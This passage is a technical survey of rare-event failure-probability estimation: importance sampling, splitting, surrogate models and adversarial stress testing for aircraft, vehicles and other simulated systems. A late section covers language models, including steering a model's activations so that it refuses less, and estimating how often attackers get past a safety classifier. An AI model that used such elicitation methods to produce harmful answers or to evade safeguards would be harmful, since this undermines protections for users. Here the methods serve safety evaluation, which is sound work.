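The usual protection is to draw some of the runs from the nominal distribution. Hesterberg calls the result a *defensive mixture*. If a share λ of the runs is nominal, then Q is at least λP everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. He generally chooses λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The nominal runs add little error if the rest of the proposal is good. In the example with one failure region, making 10% of the runs nominal raises the relative standard error at 1,000 calls from 5.9% to about 6.3%, and making half nominal raises it to 9%.

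For the two-sided system, drawing 10% of the calls from the nominal distribution caps the weights at 10 and cuts the true relative variance from 25 billion to about 5,000. That is still five times the variance of nominal simulation, and the tester usually won't notice because the calls rarely hit the missed side. With 100 nominal calls out of 1,000, each with a 0.0005 chance of landing there, the expected number of hits is 0.05.

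| Proposal for the two-sided system | Expected hits below −3.29 in 1,000 calls | Usual estimate | Error usually reported | True relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve at 3.29 | 0.00000002 | 0.0005 | 6% | about 500,000% |
| The same, with 10% nominal runs | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 6–7% | about 220% |
| Equal mixture of bell curves at 3.29 and −3.29 | 250 | 0.001 | 6% | 6% |

With 10,000 calls, the defensive mixture has a 39% chance of at least one hit on the missed side. Each hit adds 10/10,000, or 0.001, to the estimate. The estimate is therefore about 0.0005 with no hit and about 0.0015 with one, so it is hardly ever close to the true value of 0.001. A hit is easy to recognize, though, because its weight is 10 and no other failure in the batch has a weight above 0.005. A tester who sees such a failure should conclude that the proposal has missed a mode and rebuild it, whatever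 the reported error is.

When a tester samples from several proposals, the weights must use the density of the whole mixture. Suppose the tester makes half the calls from the curve at 3.29 and half from the curve at −3.29, but divides each run's nominal probability by the density of the one curve it came from. Each half then gives about 0.0005, and so does their average. If the tester instead divides by the average of the two densities, the weights double and the estimate is 0.001, the correct value. Biondini calls this rule the *balance heuristic* and notes that it is close to optimal in most situations.

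A tester may also have several candidate proposals and not know which is best. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes a guarantee for this case that Owen and Zhou proved in 2000. The tester samples from a mixture of the candidates and uses the fact that each density integrates to 1 to remove part of the sampling error. The variance is then at most a fixed multiple of what the best candidate would have given with all the calls. With equal shares of J candidates, the multiple is J, which is the same as using only the best candidate's share of the calls. The paper optimizes the shares instead, because He and Owen consider equal shares too conservative for long lists. The guarantee only compares the mixture with the candidates, so it doesn't protect against a failure mode that all of them miss.

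### When a run has many inputs

A detailed simulation may have hundreds of random inputs per run, which makes each run's weight a product of hundreds of ratios. Suppose failure depends on a single input, as before, but the proposal also shifts 200 others that don't affect failure. Shifting each of d irrelevant normal inputs by δ multiplies the second moment of the weighted results by exp(dδ²).

For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 200 inputs, the factor is exp(2), or about 7. The relative standard error at 1,000 calls rises from 6% to 18%, which is still much better than nominal simulation. For a shift of 0.2, the factor is exp(8), or about 3,000, and the error is 366%. A shift of about 0.16, which would be too small to notice in any one input, is enough to remove the advantage over nominal simulation.

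These errors come from a few very large weights, a problem called *weight degeneracy*. With the shift of 0.2, on average half of the estimate comes from about one failing run in 430, and a batch of 1,000 calls contains only about 500 failing runs. Most batches miss the runs with the largest weights, so most estimates are too low.

Widening the input distributions instead of shifting them causes the same problem. Raising the standard deviation of 200 irrelevant inputs by 10% multiplies the second moment by about 21. Biondini notes that widening works well for one input but is usually worse than leaving the distribution unchanged when there is more than one.

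Importance sampling can work well with many inputs if all of them matter. Biondini's main example is a random walk of 100 steps, each one unit left or right with equal probability, and the rare event is ending at least 70 units to the right. This requires at least 85 steps to the right and has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Raising the probability of a step to the right from 0.5 to 0.85 lowers the relative standard deviation per run from 2 million to 2.3, so a few hundred runs give a 10% error where nominal simulation would need more than 10¹⁴. Each weight is a product of 100 ratios, but every ratio comes from a step that affects the final position. The aircraft problem is an intermediate case, because an acceleration early in the run affects the outcome differently from one in the last second, and a proposal that shifts them all equally would waste much of that shift.

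### Judging a proposal from its weights

A common check on weighted samples is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

When the goal is to estimate p, the sums should cover the failing runs only. If all their weights are equal, the ESS is the number of failures, and if one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. In the example with one failure region, 1,000 calls give about 500 failures and an ESS of about 220. (Summing over all runs would make even this good proposal look terrible, because the few runs that land near the middle of the nominal distribution have weights thousands of times larger than those of the failures.)

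The ESS helps detect weight degeneracy if the batch includes some of the heavily weighted runs. It doesn't reveal a missed mode, because it is calculated only from the runs drawn. For example, in the two-sided system, 1,000 calls with the proposal at 3.29 give an ESS of about 210, almost the same as with the proposal that covers every failure.

If the failure region is known, the number of runs required can be estimated. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that in a fairly general setting this number is about exp(D), where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the proposal from the target. For a failure probability p, the target is the nominal distribution restricted to failures, and D is the average, over real failures, of the logarithm of the ratio of the target probability to the proposal probability. Exp(D) is 1/p, or 1,000 runs,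 for nominal simulation and 3.6 for the curve moved to 3.09.

These numbers mark where estimates start to become usable, and high precision takes many more runs. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events. With exp(D + t) runs, the mean relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(L > D + t/2)

where L is the logarithm whose average is D. For the curve at 3.09 and 1,000 calls, the bound is 24%, while the actual mean error is about 5%.

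Taking logarithms makes D much less sensitive than the variance to rare runs with large weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the variance can be infinite while D is finite. In the system with the unimportant lower mode at −4.5, the relative variance per call is about a billion, but exp(D) is about 4, which is consistent with small batches being off by only 0.3%.

The rule of exp(D) runs breaks down when the proposal misses a large mode. For the two-sided system with the proposal at 3.29, exp(D) is about 224,000. A batch of that size has only about a five-in-a-million chance of containing any lower failures, so it would still give half the true value. The logarithm L is about 0.6 for upper failures and about 24 for lower ones, and D is their average, 12.3, which is far from both. The full theorem allows for this, because the second term of its bound stays above 1 until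 the number of runs is extremely large. Quoting only exp(D) leaves out that warning. Calculating D also requires already knowing where the failures are.

### Certifying an upper bound

Because importance sampling can miss failure modes, Arief and colleagues give up the unbiased estimate. They aim for an estimate that is very unlikely to be much below p, even if it is well above p. Overestimating p is the safer error for an authority that approves systems whose failure probability is below a limit.

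Their method assumes that failures are *orthogonally monotone*: if a run fails, so does every run whose disturbances are at least as extreme in every input. One passing run therefore shows that all milder runs pass. The tester treats all runs not shown to pass as failures, so the resulting region contains every real failure. A neural network then smooths the region's edge, always outwards, so that the mixture needs fewer components (2 instead of 64 in the two-dimensional test). Finally, importance sampling estimates the probability of the enlarged region. This stage uses no simulator calls because the network determines whether a point lies in the region.

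In the small example, assuming monotonicity lets a single call put an upper bound on p. If the system passes at X = 3.0, it must also pass at every lower value, so p is at most Pr(X > 3.0), or 0.00135. For the two-sided system, the same reasoning after a pass at X = 3.2 gives a bound of 0.0007, which is below the true value. Arief and colleagues' method can handle failures on several sides, but only if the tester knows to check each side.

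The monotonicity assumption is plausible for a car following another, where harder braking by the car in front is nearly always worse. In Arief and colleagues' driving experiment, the lead car's behaviour had 15 random inputs, and plots of pairs of inputs looked monotone. The assumption is much less plausible for the aircraft, since an upward acceleration prevents a collision in some positions and causes one in others. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no guarantee for such systems. The bounds can also be loose. In a random-walk test, they were up to 2.5 times the true probability, which is enough to make a system with a failure probability of 0.001 appear to exceed a limit of 0.002.

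A different kind of guarantee needs no assumption about where failures lie. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a defensive mixture in which a share α of the runs comes from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest is nominal. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). They adapt a known inequality, the *empirical Bernstein bound*, to weighted runs. With probability at least 1 − β,

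p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + W × 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. A good proposal reduces V and with it the middle term. The last term covers the possibility that heavy failures exist but haven't appeared yet, and no proposal can reduce it except by keeping W close to 1.

They tested the bound on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights during a five-second flight. With α = 0.15, β = 10⁻⁶ and a million runs, the weighted bound was 0.0138. The exact binomial bound from a million nominal runs was 0.0143, and the true value, estimated from 100 million nominal runs, was about 0.0137. The weighted bound is clearly tighter, but the failure probability was almost fourteen times the 0.001 considered here, and a million runs is a hundred times a budget of 10,000. The comparison also doesn't count the calls used to learn where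 the drone fails.

In a second test, where a car must brake behind another, the gap between the weighted bound and the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the binomial bound shrank like 1/√N. The weighted bound can't keep up this faster rate, because the nominal share of the mixture keeps V above zero. Its middle term, which falls as 1/√N, therefore eventually becomes larger than its last term, which falls as 1/N.

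At small budgets, the last term makes the bound loose. With 95% confidence and 1,000 calls, that term is at least 0.0086, even with W at its minimum of 1. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.003 after 1,000 nominal runs without a failure, which is nearly three times tighter. At 10,000 calls, the single-region example with α = 0.1 gives a weighted bound of about 0.0021, compared with about 0.0017 from ten failures in 10,000 nominal runs. The two methods give about the same bound at roughly 100,000 calls.

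Many of these calls are needed because the tester doesn't know where failures lie. If the tester of the one-sided system knew that every failure was above 3.09, no defensive runs would be necessary, and no failing run could have a weight above 0.0084. With W = 0.0084, the same inequality would give a bound of about 0.0012 from 1,000 calls.

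## Can a good sampling distribution be found within the same budget?

The last section took the proposal distribution as given, but in practice a tester has to find one by running the simulator. Failing runs are scarce, because 1,000 nominal runs produce about one failure, so the methods below learn from runs that came close to failing or from a faster approximation of the simulator. On problems that suit them, they can reach a given precision at p = 0.001 with a tenth of the calls nominal simulation needs, or fewer, including the calls used for learning. On other problems they do worse than nominal simulation with the same budget.

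### How much learning a budget can bear

Suppose a tester spends A of the N calls on learning a proposal, and this proposal then divides the variance per call by G. The remaining N − A calls are worth G(N − A) nominal runs. Learning pays if G(N − A) is more than N, which means

A < N(1 − 1/G)

Learning can use up to half the budget if G is 2, and up to nine tenths if G is 10. In the small example, the bell curve moved to 3.09 has a G of about 285, so a tester with 1,000 calls could use 996 of them to find it and still break even.

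The rule is slightly too strict if the learning runs also count towards the estimate, or if several tests share one proposal and the runs used to learn it. But G is harder to deal with than A, because the tester chooses A but finds out G only after the learning, if at all. A bad proposal has a G below 1, and reducing A cannot make up for that.

The number of failures needed to find a good G depends largely on the number of inputs. With a single input, one failure is enough, because it will usually lie a little above 3.09, and centring the bell curve anywhere between 2.5 and 4 gives a relative variance per call of about 5 or less. Suppose instead that a run has 40 normal inputs and only one affects failure. A tester who centres the proposal on the average of k failing runs gets that input about right, but shifts each of the other 39 by a random amount with variance 1/k. By the formula for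 irrelevant inputs in the last section, these shifts multiply the second moment by about exp(39/k).

With one failure, that factor is about 10¹⁷. With ten failures it is about 50, and the proposal would still be four or five times better than nominal simulation. But finding ten failures takes about 10,000 nominal runs, which would leave the tester no simulator calls for sampling from the proposal.

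### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* works around this shortage by approaching failure in steps. It searches a family of distributions, such as bell curves with any mean, for the member closest to the distribution of real failures, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For bell curves with a fixed width, this is the curve centred on the average failure. While failures are still too rare to average, the method relaxes the failure threshold and averages the runs that came closest to failing.

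In the small example, the score that measures closeness to failure is X itself. The tester draws 200 nominal runs and keeps the highest tenth, which lie above about 1.28 and average about 1.75. The tester then draws 200 runs from a bell curve centred on 1.75. The highest tenth of these lie above about 3.04 and average about 3.3 after each run is weighted to correct for the shifted curve. Over half the runs from a curve centred on 3.3 fail, so the learning can stop after 400 calls. With a total budget of 1,000, the remaining 600 calls give a relative standard error of about 8%, compared with 6% if finding the proposal had required no calls and 100% under nominal simulation.

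All this depends on a graded score. If the simulator reports only pass or fail, the tester cannot tell which runs to keep from a batch with no failures, and 82% of first batches of 200 runs have none. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) rules out the cross-entropy method for its pass/fail system for this reason.

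A suitable score can be hard to define. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an AI agent whose combination of actions deletes important data. The data is either deleted or not, so the outcome alone doesn't show which harmless runs came closer to failure. The ideal score would be the chance that a run will end in failure, given what has happened in it so far. But at the start of a run that chance is p itself, so computing the ideal score includes the original problem of estimating p.

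The method also needs the density of the inputs to calculate weights. Learning a proposal takes more runs when it can shift more inputs. In the example with 40 inputs, averaging 20 runs per round would again leave large random shifts in the irrelevant ones. Rounds of 1,000 runs, with 100 kept, would reduce the error from these shifts to a tolerable level. Two such rounds take 2,000 calls, which is more than a budget of 1,000 allows, but a budget of 10,000 would leave 8,000 calls for the estimate, enough for a relative standard error of roughly 3%.

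### Splitting

*Splitting* also climbs towards failure through intermediate thresholds, but it doesn't fit a proposal. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones. In the small example, a tenth of nominal runs exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, and a tenth of those exceed the failure limit of 3.09:

p = Pr(X > 1.28) × Pr(X > 2.33 | X > 1.28) × Pr(X > 3.09 | X > 2.33) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1

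The tester draws 500 nominal runs and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. The method then generates 450 new runs from these 50 that also exceed the threshold, which restores the population to 500. It keeps the best 50 again, generates another 450, and counts how many of the last 500 fail. If 48 do, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.096, or 0.00096. This takes 500 + 450 + 450 = 1,400 simulator calls.

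If all the runs in a stage were independent, each stage would have a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 500), or 0.018. The variances of the three stages would add up to 0.054, a relative standard error of 23%. Nominal simulation with 1,400 calls has a relative standard error of 84%.

But the runs aren't independent, because every new run descends from one of 50 survivors and resembles it. The resulting loss of precision varies with the problem. If this dependence quadruples the variance of the second and third stages, the error is 40%. The table uses that assumption for its correlated case, and allows 400 learning calls for the cross-entropy method.

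| Total calls | Nominal simulation | Splitting, independent runs | Splitting, correlated runs | Cross-entropy, one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 27% | 48% | 8% |
| 1,400 | 84% | 23% | 40% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 9% | 15% | 2% |

There are two ways to generate the new runs. If the simulator can save its state, the tester copies a promising run partway through and continues each copy with fresh random disturbances. This doesn't require a formula for the nominal density. Otherwise, the tester takes the full list of disturbances from a surviving run, alters it slightly and simulates again from the beginning. The altered run replaces the old one if it is still above the threshold and passes a random test based on the nominal density. This second method is *subset simulation*. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an established method in structural engineering,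 usually with a conditional probability of 0.1 per stage.

Altering a run several times before using it makes it less similar to its ancestor, but each alteration requires a simulator call. In *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022) quote ln(1/p)/n as the best relative variance that splitting can achieve with n runs, where p is the failure probability. They put the number of calls at about t × n × ln(n) × ln(1/p) if each run is altered t times per stage. For p = 0.001, n = 100 and t = 10, the relative error is at best 26%, and splitting needs about 32,000 calls. Nominal simulation would reach 18% with the same number of calls. Bernard and colleagues conclude that splitting can't be applied directly when the budget is severely limited. The 1,400-call example needs fewer calls only because it alters each new run once and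 accepts that the run remains correlated with its ancestor.

The score matters even more here than in the cross-entropy method, because splitting discards nine runs in ten at each stage. The two-sided system, for example, fails when X is above 3.29 or below −3.29. If the tester scores runs by X, the first stage discards every run approaching failure on the lower side, and the estimate is about half the true value. Scoring by the distance of X from zero would keep both sides, but the tester would have to suspect that both sides matter to choose that score.

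### Surrogate models

Cross-entropy and splitting need hundreds of simulator calls to give a useful estimate. A *surrogate model*, which predicts the simulator's result for untested inputs, can need far fewer. Suppose the tester in the small example knows that the system passes at X = 0, fails at X = 6 and has a single limit somewhere between. Testing the midpoint and halving the interval ten times locates the limit to within 0.003 and gives p to within about 1%. Nominal simulation would need ten million runs for a standard error that small. The reduction in runs depends entirely on the assumption of a single limit. On the two-sided system, the same procedure would find the limit at 3.29 and give p as 0.0005.

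Moss and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that inputs close to one another tend to have similar results. Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every untested input a predicted probability of failing and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, picks new inputs to simulate by three rules:

- One rule picks the input where the model is most uncertain. At first it favours inputs that are likely in operation, and this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole range.
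- Another picks a point on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, where the predicted probability of failure is 0.5.
- The last draws an input at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to the nominal distribution, so that the likeliest failures get the most attention.

After each round, the method refits the surrogate model to all the results. It then estimates p by importance sampling on the surrogate, which uses no simulator calls. The method needs only a pass or fail result from each call, and the same calls also find individual failures, including the most likely one.

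Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates than other methods, with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Their main application is a neural network for detecting a runway in camera images as an aircraft approaches. It has two inputs, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. They were using the method to support certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

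A surrogate works well with two inputs, because a few hundred points can cover a plane densely. But the final estimate describes the surrogate rather than the simulator, and if the surrogate has missed a failure region, sampling it further can't correct the error. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of points, so fitting 10,000 results takes about a thousand times as long as fitting 1,000.

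Bernard and colleagues show that a similar approach can guarantee bounds on p if a graded score changes no faster than a known rate as the inputs change. One simulator call at the centre of a box of inputs can then prove that the whole box fails or passes. The method splits undecided boxes into smaller ones. The total probability of the boxes proven to fail is a lower bound on p, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound, which therefore includes any failure mode not yet found.

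The gap between the bounds shrinks like n^(−1/(d−1)) for n calls and d inputs, where d is at least 2, and Bernard and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can achieve a faster rate under their assumptions. With two inputs, doubling the calls halves the gap. With three, the rate equals that of nominal simulation, and with more than three it is slower. For a run with about 40 random inputs, like the textbook's aircraft encounter, halving the gap would take hundreds of billions of times as many calls. Bernard and colleagues stress that the theoretical bound is usually very pessimistic, but even allowing for that, a guarantee is impractical with 40 inputs.

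| Method | Graded score | Density of the inputs | Restarting runs midway | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Needed | Needed for the weights | Not needed | More inputs raise the cost of learning |
| Splitting by restarting runs | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Can be large |
| Subset simulation | Needed | Needed, up to a constant | Not needed | Can be large |
| Gaussian-process surrogate | Pass or fail is enough | Needed | Not needed | Few |

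### Disturbances that depend on the state

When a system acts over time, the most dangerous disturbance depends on its current state. A push to the left topples a pendulum that is already leaning left but steadies one that is leaning right. A proposal distribution that pushes the same way at every step can't account for this. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network that takes the current state and returns a bell curve for the next disturbance. The network only has to learn a distribution for one step at a time, rather than for 20 or 200 steps at once.

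To train the network, the tester keeps a set of runs and draws new ones from the current network. Each new run replaces an old one with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. The weights use a smooth curve instead of the pass/fail rule, so that near misses count partly and the set can move gradually towards failures. The tester then adjusts the network to make the runs in the set more likely. The final importance-sampling estimate includes every run drawn during training, so those simulator calls aren't wasted.

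Delecki and colleagues tested four systems: an inverted pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and an F-16 ground-collision avoidance system. They compared their method with nominal simulation, a version of the cross-entropy method, and PG-AIS, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the table gives its absolute relative error averaged over ten trials.

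| System | Failure probability | Nominal simulation | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way. The resulting estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, as expected when a proposal misses one of two equal modes. On the F-16, the cross-entropy method was less accurate than nominal simulation.

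The state-dependent proposal had the lowest error on every system, though the smallest errors are hard to verify. The reference values came from 10 million nominal runs. About 200 of those runs were pendulum failures, so the pendulum reference value has a standard error of 7%, slightly more than the 6% in the table.

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, nominal simulation would need between about 0.9 million runs (for the collision-avoidance system) and 9 million (for the pendulum) to be as accurate, or some 20 to 180 times the 50,000 that the method used. These ratios are large largely because the failures were so rare. The same errors imply a relative variance per call of about 300 to 2,500, counting the calls used for learning, compared with 999 for nominal simulation at p = 0.001. If the method were no more efficient at that failure rate than on these systems, it would be at best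 three or four times better than nominal simulation and at worst less than half as good. It would probably do better than that, because more frequent failures should be easier to learn from. Still, Delecki and colleagues' trials used five times the larger budget considered here, and they don't show what the method would do with 1,000 calls.

### Rare answers from language models

For a language model, a simulator call is one generated answer, and the nominal distribution is the one the model samples its words from. A failure might be an answer that a second model rates as harmful. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the input density, because the model calculates a probability for each *token* (a word or word fragment) it generates.

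Testing one answer per request can miss rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with between about 1 and 14 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

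Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the same model. They add a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they mix its token probabilities with those of the original model and can switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the vector's strength, the mixing share and the switching point using a cross-entropy objective evaluated on 10% of the requests. They then use the same settings for all 313 requests, so learning the settings adds little computation per request. They report that their estimates match those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of about 0.0001.

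The evidence for that last claim is weaker than it sounds. Each request's reference probability is estimated from 10,000 plain answers, which contain one harmful answer on average if the true probability is 0.0001. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference is zero. A request with a true probability of 0.00001 is therefore included only if its sample contains a harmful answer, and its reference is then at least ten times too high. At a true probability of 0.001, each reference is based on about ten harmful answers, which makes the check fairer.

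#### Splitting answers as they are written

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applies splitting to language models. The original model writes many answers in parallel. At set points, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers in groups with few and drops some from groups with many. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, and the method adjusts the shares so that each group's total stays the same. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the sum of the harmful answers' shares. This estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but its variance depends on whether they separate the beginnings more likely to lead to harmful answers from those less likely to.

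In the test with a failure probability closest to 0.001, Llama-3.1-8B received a request about illegal goods. Plain sampling with 10,000 answers put the probability of a harmful answer at 0.0025. Liu and colleagues then gave each method 1,024 answers and averaged its estimates over five repetitions.

| Method | Average estimate | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0 | 100% |
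| Angell and colleagues' method | 0.0057 | 129% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by harmfulness score | 0.0040 | 61% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by internal activations, then by score | 0.0031 | 26% |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), learns functions that steer an unfinished answer towards the target. Here it produced no harmful answer in five repetitions. Plain sampling would have had about a three-in-a-million chance of finding none in 5,120 answers, so the learned guidance did worse than plain sampling in this case.

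The weighted ensemble clearly did best of the four, but the comparison omits plain sampling with the same budget of 1,024 answers. Averaged over five repetitions, plain sampling would have a relative standard error of 28%. The reference estimate, based on only about 25 harmful answers, has a relative standard error of 20%. The weighted ensemble's 26% error is therefore no better than expected from plain sampling. In two other categories, where the probabilities were 0.026 and 0.038, the weighted ensemble was off by 14% and 16%, while plain sampling, also averaged over five repetitions, would have standard errors of about 9% and 7%.

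Liu and colleagues do compare the method with plain sampling on a different task, in which TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, occasionally writes something toxic. The probability was about 0.000012. They report how many plain samples each sample of their method was worth:

- 0.18 with random groups
- 0.38 with groups based on how toxic the text already was
- between 1.01 and 2.16 with groups based first on the model's internal activations and later on the toxicity score

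A poor score made splitting several times less efficient than plain sampling. Early in a story, the toxicity of the text so far is a weak predictor of how the story will end, and the model's activations are a better one. Using activations requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of commercial models may not give.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues generated stories with one toxicity threshold and then reused them with lower ones, which raised the reference probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029. The two methods with learned proposals underestimated the higher probability by about 60%, because their proposals had concentrated on the original failures and rarely produced milder ones. The versions of the weighted ensemble that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of it. Their samples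 come from the original model, so the tester can rescore them much like stored nominal runs.

#### Much rarer events

Most other 2026 work on language models deals with far smaller probabilities and models. Yang and colleagues object that learning a proposal from observed failures is itself a rare-event problem. They instead adjust the model's weights to make the event more common, guided by a smooth substitute for the pass/fail rule that gives a useful signal even when no failure has occurred. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (2.6 billion). For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, they report an average efficiency gain of over 800 times, after accounting for training.

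The precision is still modest. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. That can be enough to distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in a billion. At a failure probability of 0.001, nominal simulation with 10,000 calls is much more precise, with about 97% of its estimates within a factor of two of the true value.

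Yang and colleagues also tested a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). The method repeatedly cuts an answer at some point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the result according to a graded score. Dorman and colleagues used it to study how often TinyStories-8M writes text that is hard to read. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

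Others have adapted the staged approach. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses adaptive stages of increasing severity. Wang and colleagues replace the hand-made score of subset simulation with one learned from a model's internal representations. They estimated how often attackers get past the safeguards using the representations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. Their estimates had a mean relative error of 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger. Learning the score also requires a labelled collection of failures, found before the test begins.

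*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how to grade estimators of rare-event probabilities. Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability that a random input makes a model predict a particular token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and models with one, two or four layers. Methods that search among inputs often find none that produces the token, so they return zero. Some common measures of error then become infinite, so Parulekar and Liu propose one that stays finite and lets the user penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

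The ranking of the methods depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates of the failure probability counted roughly equally, the paper's version of splitting did better than the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An authority worried about approving an unsafe system might reasonably prefer the earlier method, even though it is less accurate.

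### Gains at 0.001 and at rarer probabilities

The saving from these methods grows quickly as failures become rarer. Nominal simulation needs ten times as many calls each time p falls by a factor of ten, while splitting needs only one more stage. The table shows how many nominal runs each splitting call replaces if every stage has a probability of one in ten. The correlated case again assumes that correlation quadruples the variance of every stage after the first.

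| Failure probability | Independent runs | Correlated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 480 | 140 |
| 0.0000001 | 25,000 | 7,000 |

These figures assume a score that ranks runs perfectly, and the gains measured in experiments are well below them. At failure probabilities near 0.00001, where the table gives a gain of at least 140, Liu and colleagues measured about 2 at best. Delecki and colleagues' results at slightly higher probabilities correspond to gains of 20 to 180, but they used a different method that had 50,000 runs for learning.

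At a failure rate of 0.001, splitting has a gain of only about 4 to 13 even with perfect ranking, so a mediocre score can easily eliminate the advantage. Importance sampling can do much better in principle, as the factor of 285 in the small example shows, but that example has one input and a known direction of danger. The gain of 10 to 20 that Angell and colleagues report is more realistic for a favourable case, and it relies on spreading the effort of learning over hundreds of requests. A gain of 10 would cut the relative standard error at 10,000 calls from 32% to 10%. At 1,000 calls, the error would be 32%, which nominal simulation needs 10,000 calls to reach.

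## What does an adversarial search for failures show, and when does it beat random testing?

An adversarial search that learns from near misses can find a failure in a few dozen runs, while random testing takes an average of 1,000 when the failure probability is 0.001. But setting up the search may use more runs than it saves, and the failing run shows how the system fails but not how often.

### Testing as a search problem

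*Policy Validation* describes the search as a decision problem for an *adversary* that controls the disturbances. In each second of the aircraft problem, the policy chooses an advisory and the adversary then chooses the next state, which here means choosing the random acceleration. For each step the adversary receives the reward

R′(s, a) = −R(s, π(s)) + λ log T(a | s, π(s))

Here s is the current state, a is the next state that the adversary chooses, π is the policy, R is the system's own reward, and T is the nominal probability of moving from s to a. The first term rewards the adversary for the system's losses. The second penalizes improbable choices, and λ ≥ 0 sets the size of that penalty. The log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole run, given its starting state.

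The choice of λ can decide whether the adversary causes a failure. In the small example, suppose a failure earns the adversary a reward of 1. Raising the disturbance X from 0 to just above 3.09 lowers the log density by 3.09²/2, or about 4.77, so the adversary gains from causing a failure only if λ is below 1/4.77, or about 0.21. With a larger λ, its best choice is an average gust, and the run passes.

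To find the most likely failure, the textbook removes λ and makes failure compulsory:

- While the run continues, the reward for each step is log T(a | s, π(s)).
- If the run ends in failure, the final reward is 0.
- If the run ends without a failure, the final reward is −∞.

In the aircraft problem, zero acceleration is twice as likely as either alternative, so a 40-second run from a given start with k nonzero accelerations has probability 2^−(40+k). The most likely failure is therefore the collision with the fewest nonzero accelerations.

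The adversary can choose among 3⁴⁰ sequences of accelerations, or about 12 billion billion. Dynamic programming is still feasible because many sequences lead to the same few states. Ordinary algorithms for finding the best path through a graph also work, because the adversary's choice determines the next state exactly. A detailed simulator has too many states for an exact solution, so testers have to use approximate methods, such as reinforcement learning, that try sequences by running the simulator.

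### Near misses as a guide

The reward above can't guide an approximate search until the search has found a failure, because a run that misses by 51 m gets the same −∞ as one that misses by 500 m. *Policy Validation* suggests replacing the infinite penalty with one that depends on the miss distance. This is the approach of *adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

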